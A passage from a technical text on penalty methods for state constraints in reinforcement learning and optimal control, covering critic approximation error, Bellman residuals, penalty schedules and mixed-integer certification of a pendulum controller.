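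That choice also tends to keep the controller further from the limit. Next to a cliff on a grid, a safe policy can choose from three directions instead of four, which lowers its maximum entropy from 1.39 to 1.10. The controller can avoid this reduction by staying further away. In the grid example, the most likely path moves away from the cliff as the temperature rises, and takes longer to reach the target.

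Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues tested whether this distance protects against noise. One task rewarded a pendulum for leaning at 40°, where its motor is too weak to hold it, and applied a penalty of 90 if it fell past 90°. They trained the controllers without disturbance, then added random noise to the pendulum's inputs and counted failures over 100 episodes for each temperature. Controllers trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and tolerated more noise. A one-legged hopping robot also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and at high temperatures it sometimes learned to stand still.

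The protection against noise was found in experiments. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and finite sets of states and inputs, and its guarantee applies to the exact optimum of the penalised problem. The guarantee does not extend to a policy that is still being trained or that relies on an inaccurate critic.

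## What approximation error does to a penalty

A critic fitted to samples always has some error, so a penalty weight large enough for the exact value function may be too small for a learned one. A larger weight can compensate for this error, but it also makes the function harder to learn.

### The margin a greedy policy needs

Let $Q(x,u)$ be the lowest penalised total from state $x$ if the controller first applies input $u$, and suppose that a critic's estimate $\hat Q$ is never off by more than $e$. From a viable state, input $u_s$ keeps the system in the viability kernel and input $u_f$ takes it out. A greedy policy chooses $u_f$ over $u_s$ only if $\hat Q(x,u_f)\le\hat Q(x,u_s)$, and in that case

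$$Q(x,u_f)-e\;\le\;\hat Q(x,u_f)\;\le\;\hat Q(x,u_s)\;\le\;Q(x,u_s)+e.$$

The policy can therefore choose the unsafe input wherever the safe one is better by no more than $2e$. One such choice is enough to cause a failure, because no later input can bring the system back. The finite-weight theorem guarantees that the safe input is better, but not by how much.

For the robot on the shelf with a one-second fall, the threshold weight was 4.4. At a weight of $p=5$, the cost of driving over the ledge is only 0.21 higher than that of the safe trip, so an error of 0.11 in each estimate can make the robot fall. To tolerate an error of 0.5, the weight must exceed 7.1. With a five-second fall, the same tolerance raises the necessary weight from 295 to 443, because discounting reduces the penalty to less than 1% of its full value at the time of the decision.

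This calculation treats $e$ as fixed, but the error usually grows with the range of values the critic has to fit. If $e$ is instead a fixed fraction of $p$, a weight can give a sufficient margin only if that fraction is below 18% for the one-second fall and below 0.34% for the five-second fall.

The margin condition is a worst case. If the critic overestimates the cost of both inputs by the same amount, their ranking does not change. An engineer can roughly check the margin by training several critics from different random seeds and comparing their disagreement with the estimated gap between the best inputs. If the disagreement is as large as the gap, the choice of input is unreliable. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the choice is reliable, because critics trained on the same data can make the same error.

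### Fitting a jump with a smooth function

Suppose the exact value function jumps by 100 at the edge of the viability kernel, and the critic's slope is at most 200 per metre. The critic then spreads the jump over at least 0.5 m.

If the ramp lies on the safe side, the estimated cost of a state 0.1 m inside the edge is 80 too high, and the controller may never reach a target there. If the ramp lies on the unsafe side, a state 1 cm beyond the edge gets a penalty of only 2, so the controller will enter it to reduce the ordinary cost by 3. A ramp centred on the edge causes both problems. The estimated cost is too high for safe states up to 0.25 m inside the edge, and the penalties 1 cm on either side of the edge differ by 4 instead of 100.

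A larger weight cannot solve this. Close to the edge, any continuous approximation has an error of at least $J/2$ on one side of a jump of size $J$, so $2e$ is always at least $J$. Raising the weight tenfold makes both the jump and the error about ten times larger. If the slope limit stays the same, the ramp also widens to 5 m.

The method can still work when the safe and unsafe inputs lead to states on opposite sides of the ramp. Smearing matters most at low speed, close to the wall, because one step then changes the stopping margin only slightly. For the weak-braked car at 20 m/s, coasting instead of braking for one 0.1-second step uses up about 2 m of the margin, much more than the width of the ramp. At 2 m/s it uses up only 0.2 m, so the estimates for the two inputs differ by at most 40 instead of 100.

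The ramp's position depends on how densely the training data sample each side of the edge. A least-squares fit centres the ramp on the edge if the two densities are equal. If safe samples are nine times as dense, three quarters of the ramp falls on the unsafe side, because errors there affect fewer samples. A learner that mostly stays within its limits samples more densely on the safe side.

Neural networks have no fixed limit on slope, but short training has a similar effect. Yoo, Zavala and Lee (2020), in *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a network to a function of one variable with limits at −5 and 5. Between the limits, the function varied by less than 1. Outside the limits, they added either a constant 50 or a linear penalty that reached 250 at the ends of the sampled range. Both penalties biased the estimates inside the limits,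 where the controller would have to distinguish much smaller differences.

Plotting the critic along a line that crosses the limit shows the ramp, and a ramp that widens as the penalty weight rises is a clear sign of smearing. In operation, the controller either stops well short of the limit for no apparent reason or often crosses it by a small amount.

### When the weight outgrows the mesh

Kim and colleagues analyse how the penalty interacts with numerical error in continuous time. They cap the penalised distance at a fixed maximum, so values outside the allowed region stay finite but can still grow in proportion to the weight $p=1/\varepsilon$.

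In one test problem, a point moves along a line at up to unit speed and must stay between −2 and 2. The cost per unit of time is 0 for moving right at full speed, 1 for standing still and up to 2 for moving left. The best controller moves to the right-hand limit and stays there, and its discounted total cost is never more than 1. But the bound on the penalised values is 5 at $\varepsilon=0.03$ and 38 at $\varepsilon=0.0025$.

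The method compares the value at each point with the values a distance $h$ away, and adds artificial diffusion for numerical stability. In effect, this replaces smooth motion with a random walk that jumps by $h$ and tends to move where the controller steers. The state can therefore cross the limit even if the policy always steers inward. In one test with strong diffusion, the walk jumps outward from the limit about 44% of the time, even though the policy steers inward at nearly full speed.

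Kim and colleagues prove that, for a suitable inward policy, this numerical leakage adds at most $Ch/\varepsilon$ to the total cost, where $C$ depends on neither $h$ nor $\varepsilon$. The inward drift keeps typical excursions to a depth proportional to $h$, and the weight multiplies their cost. If $h\le\varepsilon$, or equivalently $ph\le 1$, leakage adds at most $C$. If the designer raises the weight without refining the mesh, the bound grows without limit.

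The exact penalised value of an allowed state can never exceed its constrained value, so estimates for allowed states should level off as the penalty weight rises. If they keep rising with the weight at a fixed mesh size but fall when the mesh is finer, leakage is the likely cause.

The penalty also helps limit the error that arises because the computation can improve the policy only inside a finite box. Outside the box, Kim and colleagues use a fixed inward policy. Values there may be of order $1/\varepsilon$, but a policy with a bounded total cost can spend only time of order $\varepsilon$ far outside the allowed region, so the two factors cancel. When $h\le\varepsilon$, this error is of order $h$, and the box needs a margin that grows only with the logarithm of $1/h$. In 15 combinations of $h$ and $\varepsilon$ on the line problem, the error was at most $0.276h$.

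The requirements on the critic are much stricter. Policy improvement depends on differences between neighbouring values, so a value error of $e$ can become a slope error of $e/h$. These errors can accumulate over a number of rounds proportional to $1/h$, which is about 2,000 with the obstacle test's settings. The convergence theorem therefore requires the largest value error to shrink faster than $h^2$. If a designer raises the penalty weight tenfold and refines the mesh to match, the permitted error falls about a hundredfold, while the values outside the region may be ten times larger.

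This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In two one-dimensional tests, the median ratios of the theoretical error bound to the measured error were 6.7 and 14.1, and the highest ratio was about 2,449. Kim and colleagues also do not prove that training a neural network will achieve the required accuracy.

### Converging values and trajectories outside the limit

Even when all these conditions hold, only the values are sure to converge. Kim and colleagues warn that trajectories may still leave the allowed region at any finite weight. The line problem shows that the state can stay outside the limit even when the value is almost exact. With the squared-distance penalty used in their experiments, the exact optimum is to rest for ever at $2+\varepsilon/2$, slightly outside the limit. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, the value when starting at the limit is within 1% of the constrained value of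 1, but the state settles 0.015 beyond the limit. Reducing $\varepsilon$ shrinks both differences, but neither reaches zero.

A bounded cost limits the time a policy spends far outside the state limits. With the plain distance penalty, a policy with total cost $C_0$ spends at most $C_0\varepsilon/\delta$ of discounted time at distance $\delta$ or more outside them. For a cost of 1, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is 0.1 units of time. For squared distance, the bound becomes $C_0\varepsilon/\delta^2$, or 1 unit, which is the total discounted time in the line problem. Neither bound rules out brief or shallow violations.

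The values may look almost perfect despite this fault, so an engineer can detect it only by simulating trajectories and recording the largest violation. A steady offset that shrinks in proportion to $1/p$ suggests that the cause is the shape of the penalty rather than the critic.

### Small residuals with wrong values

The true value function is usually unknown during training, so designers monitor the residual, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation at sampled states. Kim and colleagues showed experimentally that the residual can be misleading. They built a problem in up to 20 dimensions with a known exact solution and trained networks from five random seeds, either by policy iteration or by minimising the Bellman residual directly.

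| Dimension | Value error, policy iteration | Value error, direct method | Residual, policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 0.011 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 5.6% | 0.009 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.1% | 0.009 |
| 20 | 16.0% | 15.0% | 0.004 |

The residual was smallest in dimension 20, where the error was largest. The training curves are better evidence than this comparison, because the mesh size was not the same in every dimension. In dimension 20, the value error stopped improving and then rose while the residual kept falling. The exact solution depends only on the sum of the coordinates, so a problem with a more complicated solution could be even harder.

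One reason is that the theory requires a bound on the largest residual anywhere, whereas training reduces an average over samples. Kim and colleagues can derive such a bound from the average if the residual does not change too abruptly, but the bound loosens quickly as the dimension increases. To reduce this bound tenfold, the root-mean-square residual must fall about 32-fold in one dimension and by a factor of $10^{11}$ in twenty.

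The second experiment tested controllers that had to steer a point to a target in a disc with five circular holes, with $\varepsilon=h=0.01$. One group of networks minimised the residual, while the other learned from values computed on a grid of 341 by 341 points. Across three seeds, the first group had much smaller residuals (0.018 to 0.023, against 0.135 to 0.161) but larger errors in evaluating their policies (0.057 to 0.070, against 0.015 to 0.022). From 200 test starts, the first group's controllers reached the target 0, 67 and 0 times, while all three controllers in the second group reached it every time.

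None of the six controllers hit an obstacle in a check that included the path between time steps. The unsuccessful runs stopped about 0.18 to 0.21 from the target, just outside the required 0.15. The margin argument may explain why. Staying 0.2 from the target forever has a total cost of only about 0.06, which is no more than the evaluation error of the first group. Penalised values elsewhere could be as high as 28, so the network had to resolve differences of about 0.2% of its range.

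The grid helped in two dimensions, but with six state variables the same spacing would require more than $10^{15}$ points. The grid solution also provides a controller by itself, so this experiment is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

Residuals can also be small because the equation has wrong solutions. For example, suppose a point between 0 and 2 must leave the interval as quickly as possible at unit speed. The time it needs from $x$, $V(x)$, satisfies $|V'(x)|=1$, with $V=0$ at both ends, and the true solution is a tent of height 1. A sawtooth with teeth 0.01 high also satisfies the equation everywhere except at its corners, which random samples almost never hit.

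In *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks on a pursuit game with a known value function in one, two and four dimensions. A standard network with periodic inputs reached small residuals but wrong values in all 30 runs. A network that also received the shortest distance between the players found the correct solution in all 30. The game had no penalty for a state limit, but designers of penalised controllers often rely on the same kind of residual.

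Jimenez and colleagues also propose a test that does not require the true solution. In their problem, the correct value function can have sharp peaks but no sharp valleys, so the quantity

$$V(y+h)-2V(y)+V(y-h)$$

should be at most a constant times $\|h\|^2$. At a false valley it shrinks only in proportion to $\|h\|$, which makes the fault visible for small steps. The test requires an equation that is convex in the gradient of $V$, a condition that many games do not satisfy. A steep penalty also adds genuine upward curvature outside the limit, so the constant must grow with the weight.

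A simpler check is to run the controller from many states and compare its actual total costs with the critic's estimates. This also shows how the controller behaves in operation. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2023) found that a low value error did not necessarily make vehicles and drones safe when the learned function controlled them. Training on the value function's gradients as well as its values was important for safety, because the controller uses the gradients to choose its inputs.

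For smooth problems without state limits, *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) bounds the value error using the residual of a continuously differentiable estimate. In the undiscounted problems it considers, if the residual is at most 5% of the running cost at every state, the greedy controller's total cost is at most about 11% above the optimum, provided its trajectories stay in the region checked and converge to the target. A value function that jumps at the edge of the kernel violates the smoothness assumption.

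### Data from beyond the limit

A critic can learn a penalty only from samples that include it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a function on the interval from −1 to 1 that is constant except for a jump of 1 at zero. If training checks only the derivative at random points and the value at the right-hand end, the zero function fits every sample, because the chance of sampling the jump is zero. Training on two known values, one on each side of the jump, greatly improves the fit.

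Replacing the jump with a steep ramp helps only if the samples are dense enough. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, 1,000 uniform samples all miss it 61% of the time. *Parametric Value Approximation for General-sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (2025) still describes solving such equations with neural networks as an open challenge, particularly with state constraints.

Kim and colleagues therefore choose their samples deliberately. In the problems with exact solutions, they draw 40% of the points from the allowed region, 30% from thin shells around its boundary, 20% from nearby states outside it and 10% from the larger box. This is easy when a program can evaluate the equation at any state, but a physical machine would have to violate the limit to provide samples from beyond it.

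In a simulator, a learner can restart from states close to failure. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) trained a second policy to recover from states whose safety was unclear. The program labelled the action that had led to such a state as recoverable if the second policy survived for a set number of steps, and as unsafe if it failed repeatedly. This provides examples of states where a collision is unavoidable but has not yet happened, although a failed recovery may only mean that the second policy is not yet good enough.

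Successful training can also remove the data it depends on. A replay buffer that keeps the latest 100,000 steps contains no penalties after 100,000 steps without a violation. Further training can then lower the critic's cost estimates for states beyond the limit until the controller violates the limit again. The signs are a falling share of penalised samples in the buffer and violations that return after a long safe period. Checking the critic on a fixed set of known failure states would reveal the problem before the controller crosses the limit.

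### Exploration and noisy gradients

A penalty weight that suits the final policy may be too large early in training. Suppose a route gains 10 if it succeeds, and an untrained controller fails on 20% of its attempts. With a penalty of 10 for each failure, trying the route gains 6 on average. With a penalty of 100, it loses 12, so the learner does better by standing still. A trained controller could use the route without failing and gain 10 at either weight, but the learner may stop trying the route before it learns to do this.

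Pham and colleagues describe this trade-off for collision penalties, where low values lead to reckless movement and high values discourage exploration. Petsagkourakis and colleagues likewise warn that policies tend to be over-conservative when the weight is large and to ignore the constraints when it is small. A controller that has stopped exploring rarely violates the constraints, but it makes little progress and visits a shrinking range of states. If lowering the weight for a while improves performance without causing new violations, the weight was probably too high for that stage of training.

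Large penalties also make gradient estimates noisier when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of runs break the limit and the learner updates its policy after every 100 runs. About 37% of these batches contain no violation, so they provide no information about the penalty. The average penalty in a batch has a standard deviation of about $p/100$, which is 1 for $p=100$ and 10 for $p=1{,}000$. With the larger penalty, this noise would hide an improvement of 1 in the ordinary cost.

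Designers often limit the size of each gradient step to prevent sudden changes, and Kim and colleagues clip gradients at a norm of 10. Clipping scales the whole gradient equally, so it does not restore the balance between the two parts of the cost. If a violation produces a gradient of norm 1,000, clipping divides all of it by 100, including the part that would improve the task. Typical signs of this problem are spikes in the gradient norm whenever a batch contains a violation and very different results from different random seeds.

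These problems do not always occur. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports that its policy-gradient method with a quadratic penalty was robust to the choice of penalty weight and to gradient noise. The test was a grid world with finitely many states, and the objective was to explore as widely as possible, so the penalty was less likely to discourage exploration or distort a fitted value function.

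### Raising the weight gradually

A common compromise is to start with a small weight and increase it during training. Yoo and colleagues multiply the weight by a constant whenever the critic's loss falls below a set fraction of its highest value since the last increase, until the weight reaches its maximum.

The experiment used a simulated vehicle with limits on position and speed. The penalty weight started at 0.05 and doubled each time the loss fell below 30% of its peak, until it reached 20. The comparison runs used a weight of 20 throughout, either as a fixed penalty or as the slope of a linear one. Each version was used to train 100 controllers with different random seeds for 2,000 episodes.

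| Penalty | Controllers that met all limits | Controllers that also had a low cost | Average violation among the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | 82 | 42 | 0.948 |
| Linear, constant weight | 62 | 48 | 2.051 |
| Linear, rising weight | 93 | 83 | 0.137 |

The schedule helped on every measure. The linear penalty's final weight was the same in both versions, so the difference came from training. Counting violations is not enough to judge a controller, because almost half of those that met the limits under the fixed charge performed the task poorly.

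Seven controllers still broke the limits under the rising weight, and 44 of the 83 good ones emerged only in the last 500 episodes. After 1,000 episodes, the rising weight had produced 10 good controllers, compared with 14 for the fixed penalty. Its early stages also permit more violations by design, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real machine.

This problem had only two state variables, and later results are less favourable in higher dimensions. Zhang and colleagues solved a sequence of problems with increasingly steep penalties, a method they call value hardening. With a limited computing budget, value hardening failed to converge on their tasks with 9 and 13 state variables, whereas a method that combined the equation with precomputed optimal trajectories succeeded. Adapting the penalty weight to measured violations avoids a fixed schedule, but the critic still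 has to track a changing target.

The critic's loss curve shows whether the penalty weight is increasing too fast. The loss should rise after each increase and then fall again. If the peaks keep growing and the loss no longer recovers between them, the critic isn't adapting quickly enough to the new weights. Old samples can cause a similar problem if they contain penalties calculated with an earlier weight. A program can avoid this by storing the size of each violation and applying the current weight when it reads the sample.

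## From a penalised policy to a certified one

A low penalised cost does not prove that a trajectory is safe, because the total mixes ordinary costs with penalties. Suppose the penalty weight is 10 and there is no discounting. A total of 5 can come from a trajectory that stays within the limit and has an ordinary cost of 5, or from one that exceeds the limit by 0.2 for one step to lower its ordinary cost to 3. The value function is the same at both starting states. To certify a policy, a designer must first choose a suitable set of starting states.

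### Level sets that the system can leave

One candidate is a sublevel set of the value function, which contains all states whose value is at most some number $c$. Whether the optimal policy keeps the system in this set depends on the discount factor. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the value at the next state as

$$V(x_{t+1})=\frac{V(x_t)-\ell_t}{\gamma},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the stage cost including any penalty. If $\gamma=1$ and no cost is negative, the value never rises along an optimal trajectory, so every sublevel set is invariant. With discounting, the value rises whenever the stage cost is below $(1-\gamma)V(x_t)$.

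For example, suppose a machine can run for ten steps at no cost, but must then incur a cost of 1 per step for ever to stay within its limits. With $\gamma=0.9$, its value is about 3.5 at the start and 10 once the costs begin. The starting state belongs to the set of states with values up to 5, but the machine cannot stay in that set, even though it never breaks a limit.

An invariant sublevel set guarantees safety only if it lies entirely within the limits. With a finite penalty, states outside the limits also have finite values, so the set includes some of them if its level is too high. The level therefore cannot exceed the lowest value on the boundary of the allowed region, and a single boundary state with a low value can make the set very small.

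These arguments also require the exact value function and its optimal policy. A fitted critic satisfies the Bellman equation only approximately, so its value may rise where the exact value would fall.

### Finding the safe set by thresholding

If the penalty weight is large enough, one particular sublevel set is the viability kernel itself. The finite-weight theorem of Massiani and colleagues relies on making every doomed state more expensive than every viable one. They also use the gap between the two groups to recover the kernel. For any threshold $\alpha$ in the gap,

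$$\{x: V_p(x)\le\alpha\}=\text{viability kernel},\qquad \sup_{\text{viable}}V\;\le\;\alpha\;<\;\inf_{\text{doomed}}V_p .$$

In discrete time, opening this gap may take a larger weight than making the optimal policy safe.

The table gives the usable thresholds for Massiani and colleagues' satellite. They write these in terms of rewards, with the first range as −0.0054 to 0 and the last as −4.54 to −4.53.

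| Stage cost | Penalty weight | Usable thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 1 | 0 to 0.0054 |
| Gain at the resting point only | 1 | 0 to 0.0054 |
| Gain near the target distance, at any speed | 111 | 0 to 0.004 |
| Charge for thrust and high speed | 136 | 4.53 to 4.54 |

The first range is narrow because the discount factor of 0.6 reduces a penalty of 1 to 0.006 if it comes ten steps later. But zero is a valid threshold in the first three rows, so the designer does not have to calculate one. In the last row, the range is only about 0.01 wide and begins at the highest cost of any viable state, a value the designer could hardly guess. A threshold of zero there would keep only the states from which the satellite never incurs a cost. Massiani and colleagues add that when a threshold is too strict, it may be impossible to keep the system inside the resulting subset of the kernel.

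A learned critic would have difficulty with such narrow ranges. Even with the threshold in the middle of the last range, an error of 0.005, or 0.004% of the penalty weight, can put a state on the wrong side. Raising the weight widens the gap by at least about 0.0054 per unit, so doubling the weight to 272 would make the gap about 0.7 wide, but the gap levels off at about half a percent of the weight.

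A designer who wants only the safe set can train a separate value function on the penalty alone. Zero is then a valid threshold for any positive penalty weight, although some states that cannot avoid a violation still have values very close to zero.

Even a perfect threshold identifies only the states from which some controller can avoid failure. The learned policy may still fail from some of them, so the calculation behind a certificate has to include that policy.

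### A design with a check at the end

He and colleagues do this for piecewise affine systems. The final version of their design, published in 2025, has six steps:

1. Add the min-max penalty to the stage cost or to the cost-to-go.
2. Start the critic at zero, or at the cost of a simple controller that already works near the target.
3. Run value iteration on sampled states, refitting the critic after each sweep, until the values hardly change.
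4. Train an actor to minimise the stage cost plus the critic's value at the next state, averaged over the samples.
5. Project the actor's output onto the admissible inputs.
6. Before using the controller, check the policy, including the projection, by mixed-integer optimisation.

The problem has no discounting, which keeps the sublevel sets of the exact value function invariant. But value iteration may then not converge when there are fitting errors. A discount factor would restore convergence, but He and colleagues warn that it can weaken stability.

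For the later proof, the critic subtracts its own output at the target, so its value there is exactly zero, and the regression weights each sample by roughly $1/\ell(x,0)^2$, where $\ell(x,0)$ is the stage cost with zero input. Without this weighting, the fit would mostly reduce errors far from the target, where values are large. Stability depends on the error relative to the value, and this relative error matters just as much close to the target.

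He and colleagues also prove how small this relative error must be. Let $\zeta$ bound the critic's relative error, let $\beta\,\ell(x,0)$ bound the last sweep's increase in the exact penalised values, and let the value never exceed $\kappa\,\ell(x,0)$. With enough sweeps, the greedy policy is stable and safe in a suitable sublevel set if

$$(1+\zeta)(1-\beta)>\max(2\zeta\kappa,\,1).$$

For $\kappa=10$ and $\beta=0.02$, the critic must be accurate to within about 5% at every state in the region. An actor adds another error term. Since the exact value function is usually unknown, a designer can test this condition only statistically. He et al. therefore check the trained controller directly.

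### The pendulum between elastic walls

Their example is a pendulum that a motor must balance upright between two elastic walls. The state consists of the angle $q$ from the vertical, in radians, and the angular velocity $\dot q$. The limits are $|q|\le 0.15$, $|\dot q|\le 1$ and, for the input $u$, $|u|\le 4$. The pendulum touches one wall at $q=0.1$ and the other at $q=-0.1$, and a second spring in the latter wall engages at $q=-0.12$. The model uses time steps of 0.05 seconds and has four regions with different linear dynamics. The stage cost is $\max(20|q|,|\dot q|)+|u|$.

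In this model too, some states within the limits lead to a violation whatever the controller does. At $q=0.1$ and a velocity of 1, the next step brings the pendulum to exactly 0.15. Even with the motor pushing back as hard as it can, the velocity only drops to 0.85, so the following step takes the angle to 0.19.

The training states form a 61 by 61 grid that extends slightly beyond the limits, to an angle of 0.17 and a velocity of 1.2, so that the critic also receives penalised samples. The critic and the actor are networks that each have two hidden layers of eight rectified linear units and about a hundred parameters.

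After ten sweeps starting from a zero value function, He and colleagues simulated the controller from several corners of the feasible region, which are usually the hardest starting points. The pendulum quickly returned upright, but one trajectory exceeded the limits by about 5%.

He and colleagues removed this violation by constraint tightening. They retrained the controller with limits 10% stricter, at 0.135 and 0.9, and it kept the trajectory from the same corner within the real limits. They chose the 10% by increasing the tightening step by step until the mixed-integer checks succeeded, not from the size of the simulated violation. These checks also cover starting states that nobody simulated.

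The tightened limits enclose only 81% of the original area, but the pendulum can still start in the remaining 19%, because the penalised problem has a solution there too. If the tightened limits were hard constraints, the controller would have no admissible plan from those starting points.

He and colleagues also trained the critic in different ways and compared the results against the exact value function, which took a software toolbox 9.6 hours to compute. Starting from the cost of the linear controller $u=-40q-10\dot q$ made value iteration converge much faster than starting from zero. Penalising the next state instead of the current one gave a lower final error, probably because the samples covered a smaller region more densely.

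In another test, the allowed region was a union of two rectangles, which permitted velocities up to 1.5 when the pendulum was within 0.08 of the vertical. He et al. report that the method still worked in simulation.

### Three checks by mixed-integer optimisation

The checks use the fitted critic $\hat J$ as a measure of distance from the target. Let $x^+$ be the state that follows $x$ under the learned policy. The first check covers the shell between an inner level $r_2$ and an outer level $r_1$, and the whole outer set must lie within the limits. It requires

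$$\max_{r_2\le\hat J(x)\le r_1}\big[\hat J(x^+)-\hat J(x)+c_1\,\ell(x,0)\big]\le 0,$$

where $c_1$ is a small positive number. If this holds, the critic's value falls at every step in the shell, by at least a fixed fraction of the stage cost. The system therefore cannot cross the outer edge from within the shell and must eventually reach the inner set.

The second check ensures that the system stays in the inner set:

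$$\max_{\hat J(x)\le r_2}\big[\hat J(x^+)-r_2+c_2\,(r_2-\hat J(x))\big]\le 0.$$

With $c_2=0$, this means that the next value is at most $r_2$. Without the second check, the system could jump from the inner set straight past the outer edge, and the first check would not detect it.

The third check starts from a set $X_{\text{in}}$ that the designer chooses, such as a polygon. It follows every trajectory from this set for $N$ steps and verifies that the state satisfies the limits along the way and ends in the outer set. If all three checks succeed, every trajectory from $X_{\text{in}}$ satisfies the limits for all time, because the third check covers the first $N$ steps and the other two cover the rest by induction.

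Binary variables let an optimiser solve these piecewise affine problems globally. A rectified linear unit with input $a$ between $-M$ and $M$ has the output $y=\max(0,a)$. A binary variable $z$ expresses this through four linear inequalities:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge a,\qquad y\le a+M(1-z),\qquad y\le Mz.$$

The constraints force $y=a$ if $z=1$ and $y=0$ if $z=0$. Further binary variables select the region of the system's dynamics and represent the projection of the input. Branch and bound then searches the combinations of binary values, discarding groups that cannot contain the maximum. The result holds for every state in the continuous set, up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

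For the pendulum, the first check succeeded with $r_1=18$, $r_2=3$ and $c_1=0.1$. At some states in the inner set, the critic's value did not fall fast enough, so a method that requires this decrease all the way to the target would have failed. The second check succeeded in the inner set with $c_2=0.1$. The combined proof therefore guarantees that the pendulum ends up near the upright position, but not that it converges exactly to that position.

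The proof also bounds the time this takes. If $\hat J(x)$ is at most $\hat\kappa$ times $\ell(x,0)$, each step in the shell lowers the critic's value by at least $c_1r_2/\hat\kappa$. The pendulum therefore reaches the inner set within

$$\frac{(r_1-r_2)\,\hat\kappa}{c_1r_2}=50\,\hat\kappa$$

steps. Within the limits, $\ell(x,0)$ is at most 3, while the critic's value reaches 18, so $\hat\kappa$ is at least 6. The guaranteed time is then no shorter than 300 steps, or 15 seconds. In simulation, most runs converged within 50 steps.

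### Why the verified region is smaller than simulation suggests

The outer set is a sublevel set of the critic, so its shape follows the cost function instead of the limits. Suppose for simplicity that the value is proportional to $\max(20|q|,|\dot q|)$. This expression can be as low as 1 at the velocity limit but is at least 3 at the angle limit. The largest sublevel set within the limits therefore reaches the velocity limit but extends only to an angle of 0.05, a third of the permitted range. He and colleagues also warn that the set becomes very narrow when the cost weights the state variables very differently.

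Some safe trajectories also fail the first check because the critic's value rises briefly before it falls. The third check can include their starting states because it constrains the critic's value only at the last step. With $N=3$, or 0.15 seconds, He and colleagues verified a polygon larger than the outer set.

This polygon was still smaller than the region that appeared safe in simulation. They attribute the difference mainly to their simple choice of directions for its sides. A union of several polygons or a longer look-ahead could cover more of the safe region, but either would make the optimisation harder. The controller may be safe or unsafe outside the verified region.

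### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate applies to the four-region model, and the checks include neither disturbances nor model errors. Replacing the sine of the angle with the angle itself has a negligible effect in this example, changing the velocity by at most 0.0003 per step within the limits. But a 10% error in the stiffness of the harder wall changes the velocity by 0.125 in one step at $q=0.15$, which is an eighth of the velocity limit.

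The length of the time step also matters. In the model, the pendulum at $q=0.1$ with a velocity of 1 cannot avoid exceeding the angle limit. In continuous time, an ideal spring of the same stiffness would stop it at about 0.147, within the limit, without help from the motor. The results differ because the model moves the pendulum through a whole step at its initial velocity before the spring affects its position. Here the model is too pessimistic, but a certificate could be wrong if a model were too optimistic elsewhere.

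A designer could allow for bounded prediction errors by adding a margin to the checks. Suppose the real next state may differ from the prediction by up to $d$, and the critic changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The next value can then be up to $Ld$ higher than predicted, so the first two maxima must be at most $-Ld$ instead of zero. The third check needs stricter limits and a lower final level to allow for the errors that build up over $N$ steps. These margins shrink the verified region further, and large errors may leave it empty.

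### When a check fails

A controller can fail a check and still be safe. He and colleagues recommend first finding an inner level that passes the second check, then looking for an outer level, and retraining only if changing the levels does not help.

| Outcome | What to change |
|---|---|
| The second check fails | Lower $r_2$ |
| The first check fails | Lower $r_1$ or $c_1$ |
| The second check succeeds, but the first fails for every $r_1$ | Run the third check with $r_2$ as the final level and a longer look-ahead |
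| The first two checks fail for every level | Retrain with more sweeps, more samples, a better network or a higher penalty weight |
| A trajectory breaks a limit during the look-ahead | Choose a smaller $X_{\text{in}}$, or tighten the limits and retrain |

Lowering $r_1$ shrinks the certified set. Lowering $c_1$ keeps the set but allows slower convergence and leaves less room for model errors. Raising the penalty weight may also make the critic less accurate, so it is not necessarily the best first change when retraining.

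This design uses the critic both to train the actor and to prove that the actor is safe. A good controller can fail the checks because its critic is unsuitable for the proof. Some other methods avoid this by training a separate Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory until the system reaches its target. He et al. describe these methods as more adaptive, since their own method requires learning a new policy when the checks fail.

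### From two state variables to six

The number of binary variables grows with the size of the networks and the length of the look-ahead. For the pendulum's greedy policy, He and colleagues report 20 per step, which matches one for each of the critic's 16 units and the four regions. By the same count, the third check needs about 76 for $N=3$ and 216 for $N=10$, not including any for the projection. Each variable can double the search in the worst case, and they confirm that the complexity grows exponentially with $N$.

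They also tried the controllers on a larger problem, in which three cars follow a leader that drives at 20 m/s. The target gap between cars is 20 m. Each gap must stay between 10 and 30 m, and each speed between 5 and 35 m/s. The model has six state variables, three inputs and eight regions, with a time step of one second.

Sampling is much sparser in six dimensions. He and colleagues trained on 25,000 random states, equivalent to a grid with between five and six points per variable. Matching the pendulum's 61 points per variable would require about 50 billion states.

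The table shows part of their comparison, which used 100 starting states. Total cost covers 15 steps.

| Controller | Units per hidden layer | Total cost | Safe runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, horizon of 6 | none | 21.60 | 100 |
| Greedy policy | 15 | 23.01 | 98 |
| Greedy policy | 30 | 22.07 | 100 |
| Projected actor | 15 | 23.40 | 99 |
| Projected actor | 30 | 22.76 | 99 |

The learned controllers' cost was 2% to 8% higher than MPC's in these tests. MPC had no unsafe runs partly because He and colleagues chose starting states from which MPC with a horizon of 4 could satisfy the constraints and stabilise the system. Larger networks lowered the actor's cost, but it still had one unsafe run at each of the four network sizes they tried.

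The journal version summarises the result as safety with 99% probability. With one failure in 100 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. He and colleagues report no certificate for this system. With 30 units per layer, the third check would need about 264 binary variables to look ahead three steps. They acknowledge that the method does not scale well to high dimensions, but attribute this to the number of samples needed for training.

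### How far verification scales in 2026

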